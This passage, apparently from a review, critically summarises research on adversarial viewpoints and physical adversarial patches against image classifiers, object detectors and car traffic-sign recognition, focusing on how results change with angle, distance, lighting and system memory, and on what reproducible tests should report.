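To compute one pixel of a new view, the program follows a straight line from the camera through that pixel and queries the network at $N$ points along the way. The pixel's colour is

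$$\hat{C} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} T_i\,\big(1 - e^{-\tau_i \delta_i}\big)\,c_i, \qquad T_i = \exp\Big(-\sum_{j<i} \tau_j \delta_j\Big)$$

where $\delta_i$ is the distance to the next point and $T_i$ is the share of light that gets past everything in front of point $i$. In empty space the density is close to zero, so those points add almost nothing. Once the line reaches the umbrella's canopy, the density is high and $T_i$ drops towards zero, and whatever lies behind the canopy has no effect on the pixel. Training adjusts the network until the computed pixels match the original pictures.

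A viewpoint $v$ consists of three angles and three shifts of the camera, and Dong and colleagues limit their ranges to keep the object recognisable to people. Instead of the single worst viewpoint, ViewFool looks for a probability distribution $p(v)$ over viewpoints:

$$\max_{p(v)}\; \mathbb{E}_{p(v)}\big[L(f(R(v)), y)\big] + \lambda\, H(p(v))$$

$R(v)$ is the picture from viewpoint $v$, $f$ is the classifier and $y$ is the correct label. The loss $L$ is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. $H$ is the entropy of the distribution, which grows as the viewpoints spread out, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of $H$.

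Without the entropy term, the optimum would be the single viewpoint with the highest loss, because an average can't exceed its largest value. With the term, the search can cover more viewpoints at a slightly lower average loss. ViewFool's formula resembles expectation over transformation in that both maximise an average over views, but ViewFool changes the views of a fixed object, whereas expectation over transformation changes the object and keeps the views fixed.

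ViewFool, like Madan and colleagues' CMA-Search, repeatedly shifts and reshapes a distribution of views towards the worst ones. It uses 50 renders in each of 100 rounds, or 5,000 per object. Dong and colleagues chose this approach because computing an exact gradient for a 400 by 400 pixel picture would have needed more than 300 GB of graphics memory. The search also needs only the classifier's outputs.

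### Why a single bad viewpoint is hard to hit

Dong and colleagues give two reasons for wanting a range of viewpoints. A person can't place a real camera at the exact viewpoint the search finds. The reconstruction also differs slightly from the real object, so an error at a single viewpoint might come from a flaw in the render, but such flaws are unlikely to cause errors across a whole range.

A simple model shows how much the width of the range matters. Suppose the classifier fails whenever yaw, pitch and roll are all within $w$ degrees of a target viewpoint, and the person holding the camera makes independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5 degrees in each angle. The chance of landing in the failing region is

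$$\big[2\Phi(w/5) - 1\big]^3$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Failing region around the target | Chance of hitting it |
|---|---|
| ±3° | 9% |
| ±5° | 32% |
| ±10° | 87% |
| ±15° | 99% |

For ±3 degrees, the chance is 45% for each angle, and $0.45^3$ is about 9%. Errors in the camera's position would lower it further.

This helps explain why a narrow failure can be real but hard to reproduce. A second team that aims once at the published angles would miss it nine times out of ten. With 20 independent attempts, the team would have about an 85% chance of seeing it at least once, which is why filming around an object finds errors so easily. Repeated attempts don't offer the same benefit to an attacker who needs the error at a particular moment.

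Dong and colleagues used 100 synthetic 3D objects and ResNet-50 to measure how far the entropy term widened the search's distributions. The last row is for pictures of the original 3D models and the other rows are for pictures of their reconstructions, so none of these figures come from photographs.

| | No entropy term | Entropy weight 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of yaw | 4.6° | 21.6° |
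| Standard deviation of pitch | 1.7° | 3.4° |
| Standard deviation of roll | 2.5° | 7.5° |
| Errors over the whole distribution | 92.0% | 88.8% |
| Errors at its central viewpoint | 96% | 98% |
| Errors there on the original 3D model | 87% | 91% |

Most of the extra width is in yaw. Very roughly, if the failing region reached exactly one standard deviation in each direction, attempts with aiming errors of 5 degrees would land in it 6% of the time without the entropy term and 44% of the time with it. Pitch errors would be the main cause of misses in both cases. The true regions may well be larger, because the search can settle on a narrow distribution inside a wide region.

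With the entropy term, the reconstructions caused errors for seven more of the 100 objects than the original models did. For ViT-B/16, the difference was four objects with the term and 14 without it, which supports the claim that a wider search is less likely to exploit flaws in the renders.

ResNet-50 already failed on 54% of random viewpoints within the same limits, so bad viewpoints were common, at least among renders. The search raised the failure rate to 89%, which means more than half of the errors in the final distribution might have occurred without any search.

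### ViewFool's test on real objects

For their main physical test, Dong and colleagues reconstructed eight real objects from phone pictures, with white paper under each object to simplify the background. They ran the search against ResNet-50, filmed each object around the central bad viewpoint with a handheld phone, and took 100 frames from each video.

| Object | Frames misclassified |
|---|---|
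| Warplane 1 | 100% |
| Warplane 2 | 81% |
| Pineapple | 95% |
| School bus | 100% |
| Keyboard | 100% |
| Shoe | 100% |
| Orange | 0% |
| French loaf | 99% |

The result for the orange makes sense because an orange looks nearly the same from every angle, like the soccer balls in the 2018 renders. For the other seven objects, the errors persisted while a person moved the camera by hand, so the ranges of viewpoints that caused them were wide enough to reach with a handheld camera.

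The test is still small, with only eight objects. If bad viewpoints exist for a fixed share of all objects, seven successes out of eight are compatible with a share anywhere from about 47% to nearly 100%. The 800 frames don't narrow that range, because they all show those eight objects. The published figures also don't include a comparison with random viewpoints of the same real objects. If random viewpoints failed as often as the random renders did, about half of the frames would have been wrong even without a search for bad viewpoints.

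The white paper under the objects may have contributed to some of the labels. For example, ResNet-50 called the pineapple a plate, and a white surface under a round object could look like one. For a more realistic test, Dong and colleagues left out the paper and used a chair, a keyboard, a street sign and a traffic light. They report that the search found adversarial viewpoints for all four. The street sign was classified as "street sign" with 99.55% confidence in its usual view, but as "cinema" with 58.45% confidence from the adversarial viewpoint.

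### ImageNet-V

Dong and colleagues also turned the search results into a test set called ImageNet-V. It contains 10,000 renders on white backgrounds, 100 for each of the 100 synthetic objects. The viewpoints are drawn from the distributions that the search had found in attacking ResNet-50.

Most of the 40 classifiers tested correctly classified about 70% to 80% of the renders from natural viewpoints, but none reached 50% on ImageNet-V. The best was a large transformer with 49.85%, followed by another transformer with 47.40%. Within a family of models, larger versions tended to do better.

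Viewpoints found against ResNet-50 also cause errors in other designs. When Dong and colleagues tested nine other models on them, the error rates ranged from 60% for Swin-B, a transformer, to 90% for Mixer-B. Inception-v3 failed on 82%. As with ImageNet-A, these scores are not base rates, and some of the transformers' lead may come from having different weaknesses from ResNet-50.

The 40 classifiers also included three versions of ResNet-50 with adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist small malicious changes to its input images. None of the three did well on ImageNet-V, so this training evidently does little to help a classifier recognise objects from unusual angles.

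## Repeated physical tests across angle, distance and system

The people who design a patch usually also run its first physical test and choose the camera positions. A more demanding check is to move the finished patch or the camera by known amounts and measure the effect each time. Several teams have done this since 2021, mostly with patches meant to stop a detector from finding a person or a household object. The patches generally became less effective as angle and distance increased, but not smoothly, and some effects predicted in simulation did not appear with the real patches.

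### Turning a patch away from the camera

Tarchoun, Alouani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks in a Multi-view Setting*, took 252 photographs of 18 people from seven directions and two distances. They designed a patch for the 90-degree view but did not print it. Instead, they inserted it digitally into the photographs taken from that angle and used matching points to project it into the other six views. They designed a second patch for both the 90-degree and 60-degree views. The table shows the share of people that the detector YOLOv2 still found.

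| View | No patch | First patch | Second patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 100% | 71% | 65% |
| 30° | 100% | 75% | 72% |
| 60° | 100% | 92% | 100% |
| 90° (reference) | 100% | 39% | 28% |
| 120° | 100% | 93% | 96% |
| 150° | 100% | 93% | 82% |
| 175° | 100% | 83% | 83% |

The first patch hid 61% of people in the reference view but only 7% or 8% after a change of 30 degrees. The second patch hid nobody at 60 degrees, even though its designers had included that view. Each view had at most 36 photographs, so one photograph changes a result by about three percentage points, far too little to explain the drop.

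The result at 5 degrees is odd because the first patch still hid 29% of people, even though a flat sheet turned 85 degrees from the reference view shows only 9% of its width. The comparison photographs had no patch, so the projection itself might have caused some of these misses. Projecting a blank patch in the same way would have helped to settle this.

Tarchoun and colleagues also projected a patch between the cameras of Wildtrack, a collection of street scenes filmed from seven positions. The patch lowered the share of people found from 43.4% to 9.7% in one reference camera, but only from 23.0% to 20.9% in another camera. These figures are harder to interpret because the cameras differ in more than angle. In one camera's unaltered pictures, YOLOv2 found just 7.6% of people, so the patch could lower that share by at most 7.6 percentage points.

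*Breaking the Illusion* (Schack, Petrovic and Saukh, 2024) tested two existing printed patches in an indoor scene with a bottle, a cup, a tennis racket and a few other objects. One patch has to overlap the object it hides. The table shows the YOLOv5 detector's confidence for four objects as the team turned this patch about one axis (x in the study). A value of 0 means the detector missed the object.

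| Object | No patch | −60° | −30° | 0° | 30° | 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture of a person | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Cup | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0 | 0 | 0.59 |
| Bottle | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.37 |
| Tennis racket | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.87 |

Schack and colleagues conclude that the patch works relatively well up to 30 degrees about every axis. That is generous for the tennis racket, because turning the patch 30 degrees brought the detector's confidence back up to 0.60 in one direction and 0.77 in the other. The effect also depended on direction for other objects. With the patch turned 60 degrees about the y axis, confidence for the cup was 0.66 in one direction and 0.14 in the other. The baseline is again an object with no paper on it, so part of the effect at 0 degrees may come from covering the object.

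The other patch is meant to suppress detections from anywhere in the picture. Schack and colleagues tested it with YOLOv3, as a print and as a digital insert of the same size. They scored the detector by its mean average precision (average precision averaged over object classes), so a low score means the patch works. Both versions kept working up to about 40 degrees of rotation around the x and y axes but failed beyond about 20 degrees around the z axis, which appears to be the camera's line of sight. The digital patch had a stronger effect throughout, but the simulation correctly predicted which rotations would make the printed one fail.

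The patch's position also mattered. In digital tests, the patch stopped hiding the tennis racket once its edge was about 400 pixels from the racket's bounding box. That distance may well change with the camera's resolution and the size of the patch.

### Brightness and coloured light

Digital and physical tests agreed much less when the lighting changed. Schack and colleagues varied the room's brightness from 4 to 61 lux with the camera's exposure fixed. The digital patch worked equally well across the range. The printed patch stopped working when the picture was so bright that parts of it turned pure white, and the detector then scored as well as it did without a patch. Dimming the light made little difference.

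To test hue, the researchers lit the scene with a coloured lamp, then tried to reproduce the effect by adjusting the colours of a normal photograph, using a small neural network to choose the adjustments. With the patch in the scene, YOLOv3 scored 0.40 under the real lamp and 0.14 on the digital imitation, so the imitation made the patch look far more effective than it was. The study's abstract reports this gap as up to 64%.

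The 64% therefore concerns one comparison of coloured light, not angle. It also partly reflects how poor the imitation was. The network was trained on 23 images, with four more for validation and one for testing, and Schack and colleagues conclude that colour adjustments can't fully reproduce the lamp's effect. Their test across all hues is better evidence. The printed patch failed in light with a hue between 200 and 300 degrees on the colour wheel, whereas the digital version was only slightly disturbed, at hues between 150 and 200 degrees.

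Walking around a sign to change the angle in an outdoor test can cause the same problem, because one side of the sign may face the sun.

### Screens and cardboard people

Printing each patch and asking a person to stand in exactly the same pose every time is slow, and small differences between attempts can affect the result. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) replaced the person with a life-sized cardboard cut-out and the printed patch with a flat screen, so they could show several patches one after another without moving anything.

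The tests used six cut-outs of celebrities in a laboratory with controlled lighting. The camera's distance ranged from 2 to 9 metres, its horizontal angle from −45 to 45 degrees and its vertical angle from −20 to 20 degrees. Each patch's result was the average, across frames, of the highest score that the detector gave to any possible person. The measurements were repeated with a black screen and with random noise.

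These controls matter because the detector's confidence in the cut-outs also fell as the camera moved away, even without a patch. Without the black screen, a person missed at 9 metres might count as a success for the patch. The trained patches also tended to lose their effect with distance, but with large spikes at some distances. Bagley and colleagues call performance "erratic" and suggest losses in the imaging process and ambient light as possible reasons.

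They expected the scores to form a V when plotted against angle, with the patch strongest from straight ahead and weaker towards either side. This was only roughly true, and some patches still worked at the most extreme angles. Drawing a straight line between results at 0 and 45 degrees could give quite a wrong estimate for 20 degrees.

The spikes could be real, like the narrow ranges of viewpoint that cause pose failures, or they could come from small errors in setting up the camera. Setting up each position several times would show which. A spike that appears at 6 metres every time is caused by the distance, but if it appears only some of the time, the error bars should be wide enough to include it.

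The protocol gives up some realism for repeatability. A screen emits light instead of reflecting the light in the room as paper does. A cardboard cut-out looks narrower when the camera moves to the side, shrinking to 71% of its width at 45 degrees, but a real person has depth, so the results by angle may be different for people. In a looser test with real people, Bagley and colleagues found that the patches failed under most of the shifts and rotations they tried.

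The average score also has a drawback, because it doesn't show how scores vary between frames. An average of 0.5 could mean that every frame scored 0.5, or that half scored 1 and half scored 0. With a detection threshold of 0.4, the detector would find the person in every frame in the first case and in half of them in the second.

### A fixed patch in a reconstructed scene

Even with screens, a team can measure only as many camera positions as it has time to set up. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, May 2026) covers other positions with renders of a real place. Yuan and Zhang photograph a scene from many sides and reconstruct it with Gaussian splatting. They take a patch that an existing method designed for one view, the anchor view, and add it to the reconstruction as a layer of coloured blobs held close to the object's surface. The patch then stays the same while the simulated camera moves.

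The aim is to map what they call the operational envelope, the set of camera conditions under which the patch succeeds. If $S(\theta)$ is 1 when the attack succeeds under condition $\theta$ and 0 when it fails, the envelope is

$$\mathcal{E} = \{\theta \in \Theta \mid S(\theta) = 1\}$$

where $\Theta$ contains all the conditions of interest. Each $\theta$ describes the camera's position, direction and lens settings. A success rate is the share of the tested conditions that fall inside the envelope, so it depends on which conditions somebody chose to test.

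To check the renders, Yuan and Zhang attached printed patches to three road signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder, and took about 305 photographs of each scene from different positions. They estimated the camera's position for each photograph and rendered the reconstruction from that position. For comparison, they warped a flat picture of the patch to fit each view and pasted it onto a clean render. An attack counted as successful if the classifier, a ViT, returned the attacker's chosen label.

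| Distance | Angle | Photographs | AdvScene | Pasted patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 0–15° | 62.6% | 58.6% | 50.0% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2% | 31.7% | 57.7% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2% | 0.0% | 59.9% |
| 1–3 m | 0–15° | 60.7% | 63.7% | 44.5% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0% | 53.4% | 47.2% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.9% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
| Over 3 m | 0–15° | 24.7% | 42.2% | 13.9% |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.2% | 34.8% | 8.3% |
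| All | All | 45.3% | 46.0% | 51.7% |

The third row shows that a simple simulation can be very inaccurate. Close up and at a steep angle, the pasted patch succeeded in 60% of the pictures and the real patch in almost none. Yuan and Zhang attribute the gap to the pasted patch keeping too much of its front-facing appearance.

Surprisingly, the sixth row shows that at 1 to 3 metres the real patches did better beyond 45 degrees than head-on. The table combines seven objects, and the steep views at that distance may come mostly from objects on which the patch worked well. If so, comparing rows mixes the effect of angle with the effect of the object, and separating them would require a table for each object.

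Yuan and Zhang report 99.30% consistency between AdvScene and the photographs. This figure is 100 minus the difference between the two overall success rates, so overestimates in some rows cancel underestimates in others. Counting each of the eight rows equally, AdvScene is off by an average of 6.3 percentage points and the pasted patch by 19.0. Beyond 3 metres, AdvScene overestimates the real success rate by 15 to 17 points and is further off than the pasted patch. Yuan and Zhang acknowledge the overestimate and limit their main conclusions to shorter distances.

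The consistency figure also doesn't compare individual pictures. With success rates of 45.3% and 46.0%, the render and the photograph could agree in anywhere from 9% to 99% of pairs. The study therefore comes close to the matched test that research on pose failures still lacks, but it doesn't report how often the two pictures in a pair agree, which such a test would need.

In the larger, purely rendered part of the study, Yuan and Zhang used 59 scenes from the CO3D videos and 28 scenes with traffic signs from Waymo, a collection of driving recordings. They changed nine camera settings one at a time, which gave 2,457 views per scene. For attacks without a specific target label, they subtracted the failure rate without the patch from the failure rate with it. For example, if a detector misses a sign in 60% of steep views with a patch and in 50% without one, the patch's measured effect is 10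 percentage points.

Targeted attacks on the CO3D objects worked best near the anchor view, and success dropped sharply as the camera moved away. Patches designed for the anchor view alone, without expectation over transformation, almost never worked from other views. In the driving scenes, the effect was asymmetric because a car passes a roadside sign on one side and the anchor view was not frontal. The two detectors, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, were sensitive to different changes.

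Rolling the camera had little effect, whereas in *Breaking the Illusion*, the patch stopped working when it was rotated by more than 20 degrees. These results need not conflict, because rolling the camera turns the patch and the object together, while Schack and colleagues turned the patch and left the objects upright. A report that gives only "rotation: 30 degrees" omits whether the camera or just the patch was rotated.

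### The same patch on two camera paths

Many studies of physical attacks summarise a video by the share of frames in which the attack succeeds. Bagley and colleagues argue that this share doesn't allow a fair comparison between patches. In an invented example, a patch succeeds in 90% of frames within 15 degrees of head-on, and less often at steeper angles. One camera is driven almost straight at the patch, and another passes it from the side. If each records 100 frames, the first video will probably show a higher success rate, even though the patch is the same.

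| Angle | Success rate at this angle | Frames, frontal path | Successes | Frames, passing path | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15° | 90% | 80 | 72 | 10 | 9 |
| 15–30° | 60% | 15 | 9 | 20 | 12 |
| 30–45° | 20% | 5 | 1 | 20 | 4 |
| Over 45° | 0% | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 82 | 100 | 25 |

The same patch scores 82% on the first path and 25% on the second. The score also depends on the camera's speed. If the second camera stops in front of the patch for three seconds while recording 30 frames a second, it adds 90 frames, 81 of them successes, and the score rises to 56%.

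More frames don't fix this, because neighbouring frames add little information, as with the hand-held videos of umbrellas and phones. Ten drives past a sign with 100 frames each are much better evidence than one drive with 1,000 frames. If the patch succeeds in 80% of the frames on five drives and 20% on the other five, the average is 50%, which doesn't match the result of any drive.

The model can matter even more than the path. Bagley and colleagues inserted a patch designed against YOLOv2 into photographs of people and tested several other detectors on them. Average precision was 27% for the smallest version of YOLOv5 and 78% for the largest, so if a paper names its target only as "YOLOv5", readers can't tell which result applies. Random noise alone lowered the largest version's score from 100% to 88%, so less than half of the 22-point drop was due to the patch's design. Bagley and colleagues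 also tested physical patches on other detectors, but write that the results "were not good enough to be reported". Leaving out such results makes published patches look more effective against unknown systems than they are.

The colours that reach the detector also depend on the printer's ink, the paper, the lamp and the camera's processing. The tests of brightness and hue show that such changes in colour can eliminate an effect completely. Schack and colleagues repeated those two tests with a second camera to make sure that the results weren't specific to the first.

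Papers also often highlight their best result instead of a typical one. *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025), for example, reports a success rate of up to 90% for its attack on traffic signs. This maximum can't be compared with an average over many angles, like the 45.3% in the AdvScene photographs. Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023) reviewed 94 attacks in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* and called for standardised benchmarks and evaluation criteria.

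### Traffic signs that a car remembers

Drivers experience what the car finally does or displays, which may be quite different from the detector's output on single frames. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's recognition system in real driving, and claims to be the first to demonstrate this. But this result from one system doesn't show how many others are vulnerable.

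In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested attacks from the academic literature on several commercial systems. Two of the 30 combinations worked (6.67%), compared with a success rate of 51.6% in the original papers. An attack that did work on a commercial system could be completely reliable.

The drop from 51.6% to 6.67% is large but has several possible causes. The original tests used academic models, while the commercial systems have different models, cameras and rules for combining frames. The teams behind the attacks also had not designed them against these cars. Finally, with only thirty combinations, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 22%, even if they were independent random draws from all possible combinations.

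Wang and colleagues identify the systems' memory as a likely major factor. After recognising a sign, many commercial systems keep it in memory until the car reaches the sign's position, even if the camera no longer detects it. An attack meant to make a false sign appear therefore needs to work only once, while an attack meant to hide a stop sign has to work in every frame of the approach, because a single detection puts the sign in memory.

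If the attack succeeds in a share $p$ of frames, and a car sees the sign in $n$ independent frames, the chances of success for the whole approach are

$$P_{\text{hide}} = p^n, \qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

When both attacks have a frame-based success rate of 50% ($p = 0.5$), the hiding attack succeeds 3% of the time over five frames and the appearing attack 97%. Over 20 frames, the figures are practically 0% and 100%. Wang and colleagues likewise find that ignoring memory can misstate an attack's success rate by about 50 percentage points, and that the gap between hiding and appearing attacks can be at least 93.8 points.

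Neighbouring frames resemble each other, so the real chance of hiding a sign is higher than this formula gives, and the real chance of making a false one appear is lower. A system that waits for several detections before accepting a sign would also be harder to fool with a false one.

Memory also changes which part of the operational envelope matters. A hiding attack depends on the patch's worst view, and its average score over the approach is nearly irrelevant. In the invented example, the detector still finds the sign in 18 of 100 frames on the frontal path, so a car that remembers the sign after one detection would not be fooled, despite the patch's score of 82%. An appearing attack needs only one favourable view, so a patch with a low average score could still be dangerous.

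### What a reproducible test should report

Another team can repeat a physical test, or compare it with its own, only if the report includes at least the following:

- The exact version of the model, the size of its input images and the confidence threshold, or the vehicle's software version if the test uses a commercial product.
- The camera, its exposure settings, the lighting, and whether the patch was on paper, fabric or a screen.
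- A definition of success chosen before the test. For a vehicle, this should include what the system displayed or did by the end of the approach.
- Results for the bare object, a blank patch and a random pattern of the same size, from the same positions as the real patch.
- The number of frames and successes for every combination of distance and angle, separately for each object, with the camera's path and speed. It should be clear whether the camera, the patch or the whole object turned.
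- The number of separate prints, set-ups and passes, with the uncertainty calculated across these instead of across frames.
- Every model and position tested, including those where the attack failed.

Five distances, seven horizontal angles and three vertical angles give 105 camera positions. Photographing the bare object, the two controls and the patch from each position takes 420 pictures, or 1,260 if the team sets everything up three times. That is feasible for one object but slow for 20. A reconstructed scene could supply views from the positions in between, provided that photographs cover the whole range first. AdvScene's renders were accurate up to 3 metres but greatly overstated the patch's effectiveness beyond that.
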